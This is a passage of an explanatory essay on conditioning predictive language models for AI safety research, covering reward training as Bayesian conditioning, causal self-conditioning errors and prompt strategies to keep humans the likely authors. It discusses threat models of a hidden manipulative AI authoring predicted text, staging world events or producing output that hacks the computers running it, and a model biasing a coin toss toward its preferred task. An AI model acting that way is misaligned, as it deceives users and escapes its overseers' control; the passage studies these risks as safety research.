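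A model can also have several characters, and training doesn't modify them all equally. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), what a model learns under one prompt spreads less to other prompts if the character under that prompt is far from the default character in the model's internal activity. Training the default character on another task first can bring the two closer, and later training then spreads further. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the theory of Marks and colleagues doesn't predict how coherent a newly induced character will be. A model may answer one question as a nineteenth-century speaker and the next as a modern assistant, whereas the theory of conditioning requires the same author throughout a paper.

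### The assistant in other people's lines

The idea of a fixed assistant is partly right for post-trained models, even in text the assistant isn't supposed to have written. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in a user's voice about a coin toss, where heads meant a simple probability problem and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave that result close to 50% of the time.

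Post-trained models can still behave much like base models on harmless topics. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the line as part of a programming file and completed the file. But given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time.

A fair coin is equally likely to land on either side, so the model's probabilities were biased toward the side the assistant preferred. If someone asked the same model to continue a history of the 2040s, the events in it might also lean toward what the assistant would welcome, and the reader would have no known probabilities to check them against.

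### Reading its own output as evidence

A different problem would remain even if a model's predictions were perfect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

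The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and that the opened box will contain the prize. Suppose we now let the model choose. It samples "box 1", reads its own choice as though the expert had made it, and becomes certain that the prize is there. With *θ* for the location of the prize and *a* for the choice, the two calculations are

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

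The left expression treats the choice as something the model observed. The right one uses the *do* operator, which marks the choice as an intervention, meaning that somebody imposed it without knowing *θ*. Only the right expression is correct here, and the chance of a frog is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call the model's certainty a delusion.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually looked at the paper, so the model then treats its own guess as good evidence and builds on it in later sentences.

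The result may still be a good prediction of text, because real documents are consistent about such details. It becomes an error when a reader uses it to learn about the real world. If a predicted paper contains a made-up cure rate, an accurate model will continue with a recommendation for the drug, since real researchers would have measured the rate. That recommendation is not evidence that the rate is correct. The longer the paper, the more of its argument may rest on made-up details.

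Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal and conditioning on it causes the same error. In an invented example, half of a doctor's patients have a mild illness and half a severe one, and the doctor can tell which. The doctor prescribes rest for the mild cases, 90% of whom recover, and surgery for the severe cases, 30% of whom recover. A model that is trained on the treatment records and conditioned on recovery prescribes rest 75% of the time, because 75% of the patients who recovered had the mild illness. But conditioning on recovery doesn't make a new patient's illness milder. Similarly, conditioning on a research project's success may lead the model to treat the problem as easy and choose methods that suit an easy problem.

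Douglas and colleagues describe a further error, in which a model's predictions of its own later moves are too pessimistic. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with hearts wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A model is trained on the games of players who choose at random, then conditioned on winning. A random player who starts with diamonds has only a one in four chance of completing the sequence, so two thirds of the winners started with hearts, and the model starts with hearts at the same rate. But if it started with diamonds, conditioning on winning would make it choose diamonds twice more, so it would always win.

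The model chooses moves as if a less competent player were going to finish the game. A researcher with a bold idea faces a similar choice, since the idea may pay off only if every later step is done well. If most people who try bold ideas fail at a later step, conditioning on success favors modest ideas, even when the model could carry out a bold one.

A larger model trained on more of the same data would still make these errors, because its predictions about the recorded players are already correct. Retraining the model on the results of its own choices helps. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with diamonds, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit, and they saw improvements in simple games with small decision transformers. They also note that the reward training that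 turns base models into assistants retrains models on their own outputs, and suggest that this is one reason reward training improves the models' abilities.

### Reward training as conditioning

In reward training, a model produces texts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. If the score is all that counts, the best possible result is a model that always writes the single highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect score. Developers usually prevent it by penalizing the model for moving away from the base model. With *π*₀ for the base model's distribution over texts, *r*(*x*) for the reward of a text and *β* for the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

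$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the base model. To find the best *π*, define a new distribution and write *J* in terms of it:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x) \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}} = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

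The term *β* ln *Z* doesn't depend on *π*, and the divergence *D* is zero when *π* equals *π*\* and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore *π*\*, which is the base probability times *e* to the power *r*(*x*)/*β*, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the exponential acts as the likelihood, and the trained model is the posterior. The "observation" is that the text is good, as measured by the reward. If the reward rules out some texts and is equal for all others, the result is ordinary conditioning on the text being allowed. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of actions.

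As an invented example, suppose a base model's answers are poor 90% of the time, good 9% and excellent 1%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The optimum then depends on the penalty:

| Penalty *β* | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

A user of the last model gets excellent answers without having to think of an opening that implies them. But the problem of the unwanted author remains. Two texts that earn the same reward keep the relative probability they had in the base model. Suppose a manipulative author wrote 1% of a base model's texts on some subject. If those texts earn the same reward as honest ones, they remain 1% after training. If they earn just half a point more and *β* is 0.1, their odds rise by a factor of about 148 and their share becomes 60%.

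The formula describes the best possible result of training, which a real network may not reach. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the failure of choosing the wrong target distribution from that of approximating the right one badly. They also note that their account doesn't yet explain why, during training on human preferences, the average reward grows roughly as the square root of the divergence from the base model.

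Hubinger and colleagues list reward training with such a penalty as one way to condition a predictor, though they are unsure that this description is accurate. Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not fully support the general claim that fine-tuning is conditioning. One reason is the coin toss, since the outcome of a fair toss is not evidence about the character who will do the task afterwards. Another is that post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack, though these made up less than 1% of the total in one of the studies that Marks and colleagues cite.

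### Whether reward training adds new abilities

If reward training only reweights texts that the base model could already have written, a sufficiently good prompt might bring out the same work. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues tested this on tasks with answers that a program can check. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this is

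$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Reward-trained models did better than their base models when each had only one attempt at a problem. With many attempts, the base models caught up and solved problems that the trained models never solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce all the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the trained models could solve.

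Two invented problems show how both results can hold. The base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, the model solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average success rate from 3% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

The measure has a weakness at large *k*, because enough attempts will produce a correct answer by luck. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. A correct final answer is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than a correct proof.

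*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard reward training but attributes it to the choice of problems. Training can only reinforce correct solutions that the model happens to produce. On problems just beyond the model's reach, every attempt fails, so none earns a reward. The paper proposes a curriculum in which the model works up to hard problems through easier ones.

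Suppose a hard problem needs two tricks, and the model finds each one once in a thousand attempts, so it finds both together once in a million. A thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail. On an easier problem that needs only one of the tricks, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and training can reinforce that success. Once the model uses each trick half the time, it solves the hard problem in a quarter of its attempts.

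Whether the trained model has gained a new ability is then partly a matter of definition. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense the base model can already produce every proof. But it matters how small that probability was. A solution that is improbable by 10 bits turns up about once in a thousand samples, and it is fair to say that training selected it. No feasible amount of sampling would find a solution that is improbable by 300 bits, and no one who lacked the solution could write a prompt that made it likely.

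Other evidence is also mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. They also cite one in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Outside language, reward training can clearly create new abilities. Networks that started with random weights reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go through reward training alone. Marks and colleagues expect the view that post-training only selects from what a model learned in pretraining to become less accurate as developers do more post-training. However, they had not noticed their own theory of characters becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

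### How the results of 2026 came about

The mathematical results of 2026, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT and a new bound on the zeta function, came from systems that worked at length on a real problem, in the second case after hundreds of failed ideas, rather than from a base model given the title of a future paper. The published accounts don't reveal how much of the ability came from pretraining and how much from later training, so they can't settle the dispute over selection. They do show that the systems had a great deal of computation and the opportunity to discard what didn't work, which prompting alone doesn't provide.

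A model needs far fewer attempts to produce a correct proof if each step is checked along the way, which conditioning on an impressive title does not do. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right in one attempt out of ten. Sampling complete proofs until one is correct would take about 10²⁰ attempts. If a program can check each step before the model goes on to the next, about 200 attempts at single steps are enough.

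Prompting alone is therefore unlikely to match these results. To do so, it would have to let the predicted author reason at length and check the work, as the successful systems did. As the reasoning grew longer, more of the text would be the model's own output, and the checks would have to come from outside that text to keep the model from treating its guesses as findings.

In AI safety research, however, often no program can check whether a step is correct or merely persuasive. People or other models have to judge, and training on their judgments makes a model more likely to produce whatever convinces them.

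## Choosing conditions that keep humans the likely authors

If nobody can check whether safety research is right, it matters who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore look for prompts that make a human the most likely author, even when the requested work is better than anything humans have published. But unusual details make every such prompt less probable, and by the simulation-risk formula this makes a manipulative AI more likely to be the author, if one already exists in the predicted world.

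### Requests for the near future

The simplest precaution is to ask for text from a date before anyone is likely to have built a dangerous AI. In a follow-up to the post about Alice, Jermyn suggested asking for the contents of the Alignment Forum five years from now, or sooner if five years seemed too dangerous. This prompt doesn't condition on anything unusual, since the forum will probably still exist. A user could also condition on researchers having spent more time on the most important problems, which is only mildly improbable, or request a 2027 post in which Paul Christiano explains what the field should have worked on for the past five years. Even a reader who disagreed with that post might learn where current plans go wrong.

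Shortening the horizon is safer only if the request also becomes more modest. Suppose again that an AI takeover has a 3% chance of happening each year (an invented figure), and that afterwards the AI supplies any text a user might request. One user asks for ordinary forum posts, which humans will write in any year before a takeover, and another asks for a full solution to alignment.

| Years ahead | Ordinary posts: chance of a human author | Chance that humans have a solution, if no takeover | Full solution: chance of a human author |
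|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 86% | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 74% | 5% | 12% |
| 25 | 47% | 30% | 21% |

An earlier date is always better for ordinary posts, but it is worse for the solution because humans would almost never find one within a year. Hubinger and colleagues give the same warning without numbers.

Some evidence suggests that language models can predict research a short way ahead. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned model outperformed human experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work, without running any experiments. It also handled unpublished ideas, though the researchers could not rule out that it relied on misleading surface features. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models. Giving a model knowledge from earlier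 experiments in the same setting improved its ranking of untried changes by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the real ranking. This helped more than switching to another model or having it reason longer.

Both studies had models predict the outcome of an experiment that somebody had already described. To write a forum post dated five years from now, a model would also have to predict which experiments people choose, what they conclude, and what they try next. The results support asking a model which of ten planned experiments to run first, but they provide little evidence on whether asking for the tenth experiment in a series nobody has started would work.

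### Worlds in which AI development stopped

For a longer horizon, the user can describe an event that would keep anyone from building a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys the chip factories, a diplomatic crisis that breaks the supply chain, a steep rise in the price of computing, or a catastrophic solar flare. They also consider an all-out nuclear war that some safety researchers survive, after which the survivors could keep working for a long time without the risk of another AI. An event is suitable if it is reasonably likely by the model's estimate and would slow AI development a great deal, even if nobody wants it to happen.

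Such a condition reduces one danger and increases another. Let *n* be the prior probability that no manipulative AI exists yet, *c* the probability of the event in a world without one, and *f* the chance that a dangerous AI appears later in spite of the event. If a hidden AI would always stage the event, and any dangerous AI would write the requested text, then

$$P(\text{AI author} \mid \text{event}) = \frac{ncf + (1-n)}{nc + (1-n)}$$

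The following figures are invented, with *n* at 0.999.

| Condition | Probability of the event, *c* | Later risk, *f* | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Export ban on chip designs | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Loss of the chip factories | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| Worldwide ban lasting decades | 0.01% | 1% | 91% |

Losing the factories reduces the later risk from 50% to 10% and is still ten times as probable as a hidden AI. The worldwide ban nearly eliminates the later risk but is only a tenth as probable as a hidden AI, so a hidden AI becomes the most likely author. A condition that removes AI helps only if it lowers the later risk by more than its improbability raises the chance that a hidden AI staged it. These comparisons assume that a hidden AI would always stage the event. If it did so one time in a hundred, the chance of an AI author would be about 10% under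 either condition.

The cause of the event also matters. A ban, like the treaty in the earlier example, may be a response to an AI disaster. An earthquake that destroys chip factories is not evidence of such a disaster, because it would be equally likely whatever AI systems were doing. However, without new chips, researchers couldn't train large models, so they would have to work on theory or on old hardware. After a nuclear war, there would also be far fewer researchers.

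In a follow-up, Jermyn prefers a milder event, in which the United States bans the export of designs for AI chips. Manufacturers would lose a few years building new factories in the country, and since governments often pass protectionist laws, the ban shouldn't be very improbable to a model. The user could use the extra years to steer the predicted civilization away from AI for good, perhaps through a new religion that sees dignity only in human work. The order matters because an AI behind the scenes is a natural explanation for a series of odd changes in human values, and that explanation is weaker if the prompt has already made AI very unlikely for the period. Jermyn suggests moving forward in small steps, perhaps a month at a time, and looking for a likely path at each one.

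Nobody has shown that a prompt can reliably keep humans the likely authors of the text a model predicts. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), adding a date to a prompt did not measurably change the simulated literature, but adding more specific context did. The study concludes that simulating a real alternative history will require changes deeper than the prompt. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues listed as an open question how a model's predictions change as conditions get stranger. They proposed comparing the effects of stating that "GPU production has gone down significantly", that all AIs have spontaneously melted, and that it is currently ancient Greece.

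They also suggest a test with a known right answer, in which the model receives an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook with the number of spatial dimensions changed to seven. The model might continue with science fiction, reproduce the original textbook, or work out the correct physics for seven dimensions. Only the last would be the kind of inference needed to predict a world without AI.

### Patient Research

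*Conditioning Generative Models* describes the most elaborate world of this kind, called "Patient Research". In the prompt, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in 2000. The law treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and computers run only software that an authority has inspected and signed. Humanity also spends 2% of its economic output on alignment. All of this continues for two thousand years. Some people break the ban, but none builds a system with human-level ability in any of the areas the prompt lists.

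The prompt describes a future in which researchers announce in the year 4000 that they have solved the problem and publish a textbook with proofs. Over the next hundred years, others build proof-checking machines under strict supervision and use them to verify the book, while independent researchers read it and find no errors. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:" and the model writes the book.

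The ban is supposed to keep dangerous AI out of the predicted world, and the long period gives humans time to solve the problem if they can. But a ban is unlikely to last that long even if it has only a small chance of collapsing each year. If that chance is 0.1%, the ban survives two thousand years 13.5% of the time, which adds 2.9 bits of improbability to the prompt. With the earlier figures for a hidden AI, the whole prompt can have at most 3.3 bits of improbability if the user wants a 99% chance of a natural world. At a 1% chance of collapse per year, the ban's survival alone adds 29 bits.

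Jermyn accepts that the world the prompt describes is improbable, but says this is because it is hard to describe a probable world in detail, not because alignment is hard. A shorter prompt with fewer laws and percentages would describe a more probable world, but it might also allow for an AI that the details were meant to exclude.

The starting date causes a separate problem, because a model trained on today's text has learned that nobody banned this research in 2000. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model's training data runs up to 2022 and a user conditions it on a nuclear war in 2020. The model might predict text from an alternative past, as intended, but it might also predict fiction, or text from a world where a superintelligence has tampered with the records.

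Jermyn would guard against underestimating the time or money needed by sampling several textbooks from worlds with different schedules, budgets and restrictions, comparing them, and running their proofs through real-world checkers. This should catch errors that differ from book to book, but not a mistake the model makes in every world or a manipulator who gives the same bad advice each time. Jermyn also says the plan depends heavily on the model staying accurate under any condition and being able to predict long periods.

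The follow-up drops the first of these assumptions and supposes that the model can predict futures consistent with its training data, but not alternative pasts. Jermyn imagines a prompt whose conditions should have prevented the industrial revolution. Because airplanes were so common in the training data, the model may still include them, producing a history that is neither the real one nor a sensible alternative. All conditions must therefore come after the end of the training data, so the ban can no longer start in 2000 and has to deal with every AI system that exists when it starts.

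A reader doubted that anyone would have a model able to predict a thousand years ahead before somebody built a dangerous one. Jermyn was unsure, but hoped that a good model could take shortcuts, so that doubling the length of the prediction would less than double the computation required. Such shortcuts would still not supply the research in the textbook.

### Researchers with their own predictor

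The people in a predicted future may also have predictive models, and will probably want to use them. The model then has to predict the answers of a system like itself, and those answers affect what happens next. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that a stock's price will fall, and traders who believe the forecast sell, which makes the price fall. A forecast of a rise might have come true in the same way, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast the model gives.

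One worry is that a model might favor forecasts that make the world easier to predict, and dead people are more predictable than living ones. Ordinary training neither rewards nor penalizes this, because the model's predictions never influenced the text it learned from.

One could condition on everybody ignoring the model's output. But it would be strange for people to ignore such a useful tool, and the best explanation might be that an AI already controls the world. A better version has people promise in advance to look at the output only if a random number allows it, then conditions on a number that forbids it. But the model may predict that somebody tampered with the random number generator, and other predictors may still exist. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI, not even a harmless one.

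A reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* raised the same problem for Patient Research, since the predicted researchers might start predicting further researchers. The reader suggested doing this deliberately through HCH, a scheme in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Jermyn objected that a world with enough processors for this would probably not restrict access to them carefully enough, and that someone else there would build an unsafe AI, so it seemed better to have no such processors.

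### Many requests at once

If each request can cover only a few years, a user can still get more work by making many requests. Hubinger and colleagues would give each run a different part of the problem and keep every condition fairly probable. The user doesn't have to find all the parts alone, and can use one request to ask how researchers would divide the problem. Jermyn expects this to work well if alignment consists of many separate questions, but not if it needs one long line of thought.

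Each run also carries some risk that the output comes from a deceptive AI. If that risk is independent across runs and has the same probability *p* in each, the first such output will come after about 1/*p* runs on average, or about 50 runs at a 2% risk. For questions with short answers, a majority vote can help. With nine independent runs and a 5% risk in each, deceptive authors would hold a majority only about once in 30,000 votes. But this assumes that a deceptive author in the minority can't do damage in some other way. Hubinger and colleagues mention an output that tries to hack the computers running the model.

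Putting the results of one run into the prompt for the next allows a longer line of thought, but it makes human authorship less likely. A user could request five years of research, condition on that research existing today, and request five more. That research is much less likely to appear overnight than over five years. Suppose its overnight appearance has a probability of one in a thousand in a natural world. If *n* is 0.999 and a hidden AI can always stage it, the second run comes from a natural world half the time. If another batch of results is equally improbable, the natural share for the third run falls to 0.1%.

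At some point, the model may correctly infer that a predictor like itself wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues still consider this dangerous, because the model might expect such a predictor to be misaligned.

Jermyn's follow-up allows a user to read one answer and use it to think of a better question. The second prompt then describes an ordinary world where the first answer's results don't exist yet. This works if the user learns from the first answer that a neglected subject deserves attention, because the user can then ask for work on that subject. It is harder if the next question makes sense only to someone who has seen the first result.

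### One request or two?

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* examines the choice between separate and joint requests with a plan that has two independent steps. The easy step would succeed in the real world with probability *x*₁ = 0.9 and the hard one with probability *x*₂ = 0.1. The user can request a world in which both succeeded, request each step's result separately, or carry out one or both steps in reality. As in the simulation-risk formula, a natural world always provides a usable result and a manipulated one means failure. The chances of success for a joint request and for two separate ones are

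$$\frac{n x_1 x_2}{n x_1 x_2 + 1-n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n x_1}{n x_1 + 1-n} \times \frac{n x_2}{n x_2 + 1-n}$$

The first two columns of results below follow from the plan as described. The last one changes it so that both steps are hard.

| Method | *n* = 0.9 | *n* = 0.5 | Both steps at 0.1, *n* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint request | 45% | 8% | 8% |
| Two separate requests | 42% | 4% | 22% |
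| Request the hard step, do the easy one | 43% | 8% | 5% |
| Request the easy step, do the hard one | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Do both without the model | 9% | 9% | 1% |

Each request brings some risk of a hidden AI, even if its condition is easy to meet. Two separate requests therefore take that risk twice. A joint request takes it once, but its condition is less probable. Adding the easy step to the hard one only reduces the condition's probability from 0.1 to 0.09, so it is better to combine them. Adding a second hard step reduces it from 0.1 to 0.01, and separate requests become much better. In general, separate requests win when

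$$x_1 + x_2 < 2 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Lucassen and Hubinger found it odd that a joint request always beats requesting one step and doing the other. It means that if the two halves of a solution are independent, asking for the missing half is worse than asking for the whole solution, provided the model can produce the whole. The formulas also assume that the requests go wrong independently. If they tend to go wrong together, two separate requests do better than the table suggests.

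The calculation is different when the main danger is running out of time. In one example, a plan for solving alignment takes an average of 35 years and dangerous AI arrives in an average of 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the plan finishes first 8% of the time. Suppose that each request to a model saves five years but has an independent 20% chance of causing disaster (both figures are invented). One request raises the overall chance of success to 19%, two to 32%, and three to 39%. A fourth lowers it to 38%, because by then the plan would probably be on time anyway and saving another five years is no longer worth the risk.

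### Checking the output instead

A user could also accept that an AI may have written the text and allow only outputs that can't do harm. Hubinger and colleagues consider requiring a proof that a computer can check. A sound checker gives the same verdict no matter who wrote the proof, so a user could still use a result like the 3-SAT algorithm if an AI wrote it.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that using software to check proofs probably won't be enough for alignment. We can't state most of what we want from a powerful AI as theorems, the checking software may have flaws, and the output may manipulate a human who reads it. The rest of the paper's analysis assumes that reading a malign superintelligence's predicted output is always fatal, which is deliberately pessimistic and much too strong for a weak model.

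The theorem may be the weakest point, even if its proof is correct. Suppose a textbook proves that a control program will only send commands from an approved list. That list could still include a command that shuts down a hospital's power. If the predicted author wrote both the list and the proof, the reader still has to judge whether the list is safe.

It is safer for the user to write the theorem first and let the checker report only whether the model has found a proof. The author then has almost no way to influence the user, but the user learns little except that the theorem is true. That is very useful for a mathematical conjecture and much less useful for someone who wants to know how to build a safe AI and doesn't yet know what to prove.

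### Worlds with better AI

Only malign AI authors are dangerous in this way, so another option is to make a benign AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on all the major developers having chosen a method that seems relatively safe, such as whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. The model could then infer that an AI wrote very advanced work without disastrous results.

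The user still has to know which method to name, and anyone who knows a safe method could use it directly. The advantage of prediction is that the user can add features to the condition that the real world lacks, such as more cooperation between companies or more thorough testing. Each addition makes the condition less probable.

A user who doesn't know how a method works could condition on news reports that it works. Whether this helps depends on the probability the model already assigns to the method working. Suppose developers announce success half the time if a method works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. An initial probability of 50% would then rise to 91% after the announcement. An initial probability of 0.1% would rise to only 1%, and the model would treat the announcement as almost certainly a mistake or a deception.

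A prompt meant to exclude AI altogether can also mention that, if anyone did build one, the accepted way to do it would be relatively safe. Hubinger and colleagues recommend this as a backstop rather than the main plan, because they think people don't know enough about aligning powerful AI to rely on it.

A developer could also ask the model how to condition it. Humans are more likely to make progress on that question than to fully solve alignment, so the predicted answer is more likely to have a human author. The developer would still need a safe prompt for this request, and the predicted researchers might answer that there is no safe way to get powerful work from such a model. By then, a developer that had relied on finding a safe way would have wasted its lead.

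### Editing what the model believes

All these prompts are weak because a user can only supply text saying that no AI exists, and a hidden AI could have arranged for that text to appear. Lucassen and Hubinger ask whether one could train a model to accept an "omniscient narrator", whose statements about the world it would treat as true rather than as documents somebody wrote. Hubinger and colleagues would most like tools that directly change the model's internal account of the world, so that a user could remove all other AIs from it. An improbable condition would then no longer make a hidden AI more likely, because the user would have set the probability of such an AI to zero instead of offering evidence against it.

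Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such changes go by checking whether a model used an implanted fact in related questions several steps removed, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally in the same way as real knowledge. Prompts and direct edits to the model's internals failed these tests. Training the model on many generated documents that agreed with the fact often succeeded, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and the model represented them differently from real knowledge.

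It is difficult to implant the belief that AI does not exist, because it contradicts much recent text about companies, chips, schools and politics, and the model would have to revise what it learned from all of that text consistently. Belief in a smaller change, such as the closure of one chip factory, might hold up much better. Training on generated documents also exposes the model to more AI-written text, which may make it more likely to infer an AI author.

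Direct edits have worked for simpler changes, such as when van Adrichem and colleagues shifted verb tenses, but a consistent history of a world without computers is much more complex than a consistent tense.

### Asking for less

The remaining proposal is to give up on superhuman output and ask only for what a human would be likely to write. Hubinger and colleagues think this could still be very useful. A model that imitates one researcher could be conditioned on that person having slept well and being in a good mood. Researchers do much better work on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of best days would be valuable for designing experiments, criticizing arguments and writing code. A good night's sleep is common, so conditioning on it hardly raises the probability that an AI wrote the text.

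Hubinger and colleagues expect careful conditioning to work up to a limit, which is what some group of humans could achieve in about five years. Because of this limit, they don't offer conditioning as a way to align arbitrarily capable systems. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will stay below the limit, and that people can use those models to find a way to align the next ones.

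Humans are sometimes unlikely to have done work that they could do. A team of mathematicians might have found the 3-SAT algorithm within five years, but an AI found it first. In such fields, the prompt has to rule out AI authors even when the request is well within human ability.

Conditioning on human authors has other drawbacks. A model needs to reason at length to do difficult work, and for safety that reasoning should also be a prediction of a human's. But people divide problems into steps that suit people. A model may be better at different steps, in which case it would do worse if it had to copy the human ones. The user could condition on a person who happens to have the model's strengths and weaknesses, but someone who recalls thousands of papers and miscounts the letters in a word closely resembles a language model, so this condition may make a human author less likely.

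A model that predicts a human will also say it is human if asked. Hubinger and colleagues consider having it predict a human who pretends to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers as if they came from an AI. They note that this, too, could make the prompt strange enough that the model predicts an AI author, which the prompt was supposed to prevent.

These precautions also depend on every user taking them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an employee of a careful company who, out of curiosity, asks the model about their future great-grandchildren, or about stock prices in the year they plan to retire. These requests sound modest, but both require the model to predict text from decades ahead, and neither rules out an AI as the author.

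## Changing the training data instead of the prompt

Even if a company prompts a model carefully, one curious employee can undo that by writing a different prompt. Changes to the training data are harder to undo by accident because they affect every prediction the model makes, whoever writes the prompt.

A prompt only supplies an observation. The training data determine what probability the model assigns to each explanation before the prompt, and how well each explanation fits the prompt. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against an AI author, and a prompt is 10,000 times as likely to come from an AI as from a human. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favor of an AI. If different training data had started the model at a million to 1 against, the same prompt would leave the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of a human.

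Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could build a condition into the training data by removing the evidence against it. For example, to get predictions from a world without large chip factories, a developer could delete the articles that mention them. However, the model might learn that someone deletes such articles, and then predict filtered text from our world instead of text from a world without the factories.

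### Date and source labels

A heading dated 2050 suggests fiction because every such heading in the training data was written before 2050. Hubinger and colleagues propose labeling every training text with its true date and web address. A novelist can put "2050" at the top of a story, but the label would still give the year the story appeared. A user who wanted a forecast would put the future date in the label.

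In the earlier example, a heading dated 2050 raised the probability of a real future text from one in a million to 1%. If a reliable label were a thousand times stronger evidence than that heading, it would raise the same starting probability to 91%.

The labels would appear at random points in the text, with the date and address in random order, an idea that Hubinger and colleagues credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. A user could then open a label after any passage and let the model fill it in. If the model labeled a supposed 2050 paper with "2024" and the address of a fiction website, the user would know that the prompt had failed.

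All of this requires true labels throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to true labels as visibly as possible, so that the model does not treat any label as possibly false. A false date in a user's prompt should do no harm if the model has learned to predict only its training data, but it could if the model has learned to predict any similar stream of text, including prompts.

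Accurate dates can be hard to get. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used a library collection that sometimes dates a journal issue by the year the journal began, so an issue from the 1960s could be mistaken for a text from before 1913. A model trained on many such labels would learn that dates are unreliable, and a 2050 label would then be weaker evidence that a text was written in 2050.

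### Training in order of time

Developers could also train the model on texts in chronological order, so that it always predicts text newer than what it has already seen. A request for next month's forum posts would then resemble its training task.

Hubinger and colleagues point out a difficulty with longer forecasts. Twenty years of text in yearly batches gives the model only 19 one-year jumps. Daily batches give it about 7,300 jumps, but each covers only a day. Neither schedule contains a 24-year jump. A model that forecasts short steps well could take many of them in a row, but it would then base each forecast on its earlier ones.

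Finance researchers have trained families of models with a separate training-data cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, to keep a model from "forecasting" market movements it had already read about. The largest of these models has 4 billion parameters, according to Luo and colleagues. Researchers could use such families to measure how forecasts get worse further past the cutoff, since the later text already exists for comparison.

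In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided their data by date only during fine-tuning. They gave models a research question and up to five earlier papers and asked for a proposal with a hypothesis, a method and an experimental plan. The 2,823 training examples came from papers at three machine-learning conferences in 2024. For each paper, a language model reconstructed a proposal and the reasoning that could have led to it. The test used 819 papers from 2025.

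Their measure, the Future Alignment Score, checks whether a proposal anticipates something that people later published. A program finds the ten papers from 2025 that most resemble the proposal, and another language model rates how well each one matches. With *s* for the rating and *R*₁₀ for the ten papers, the score of a proposal *P* is the highest rating:

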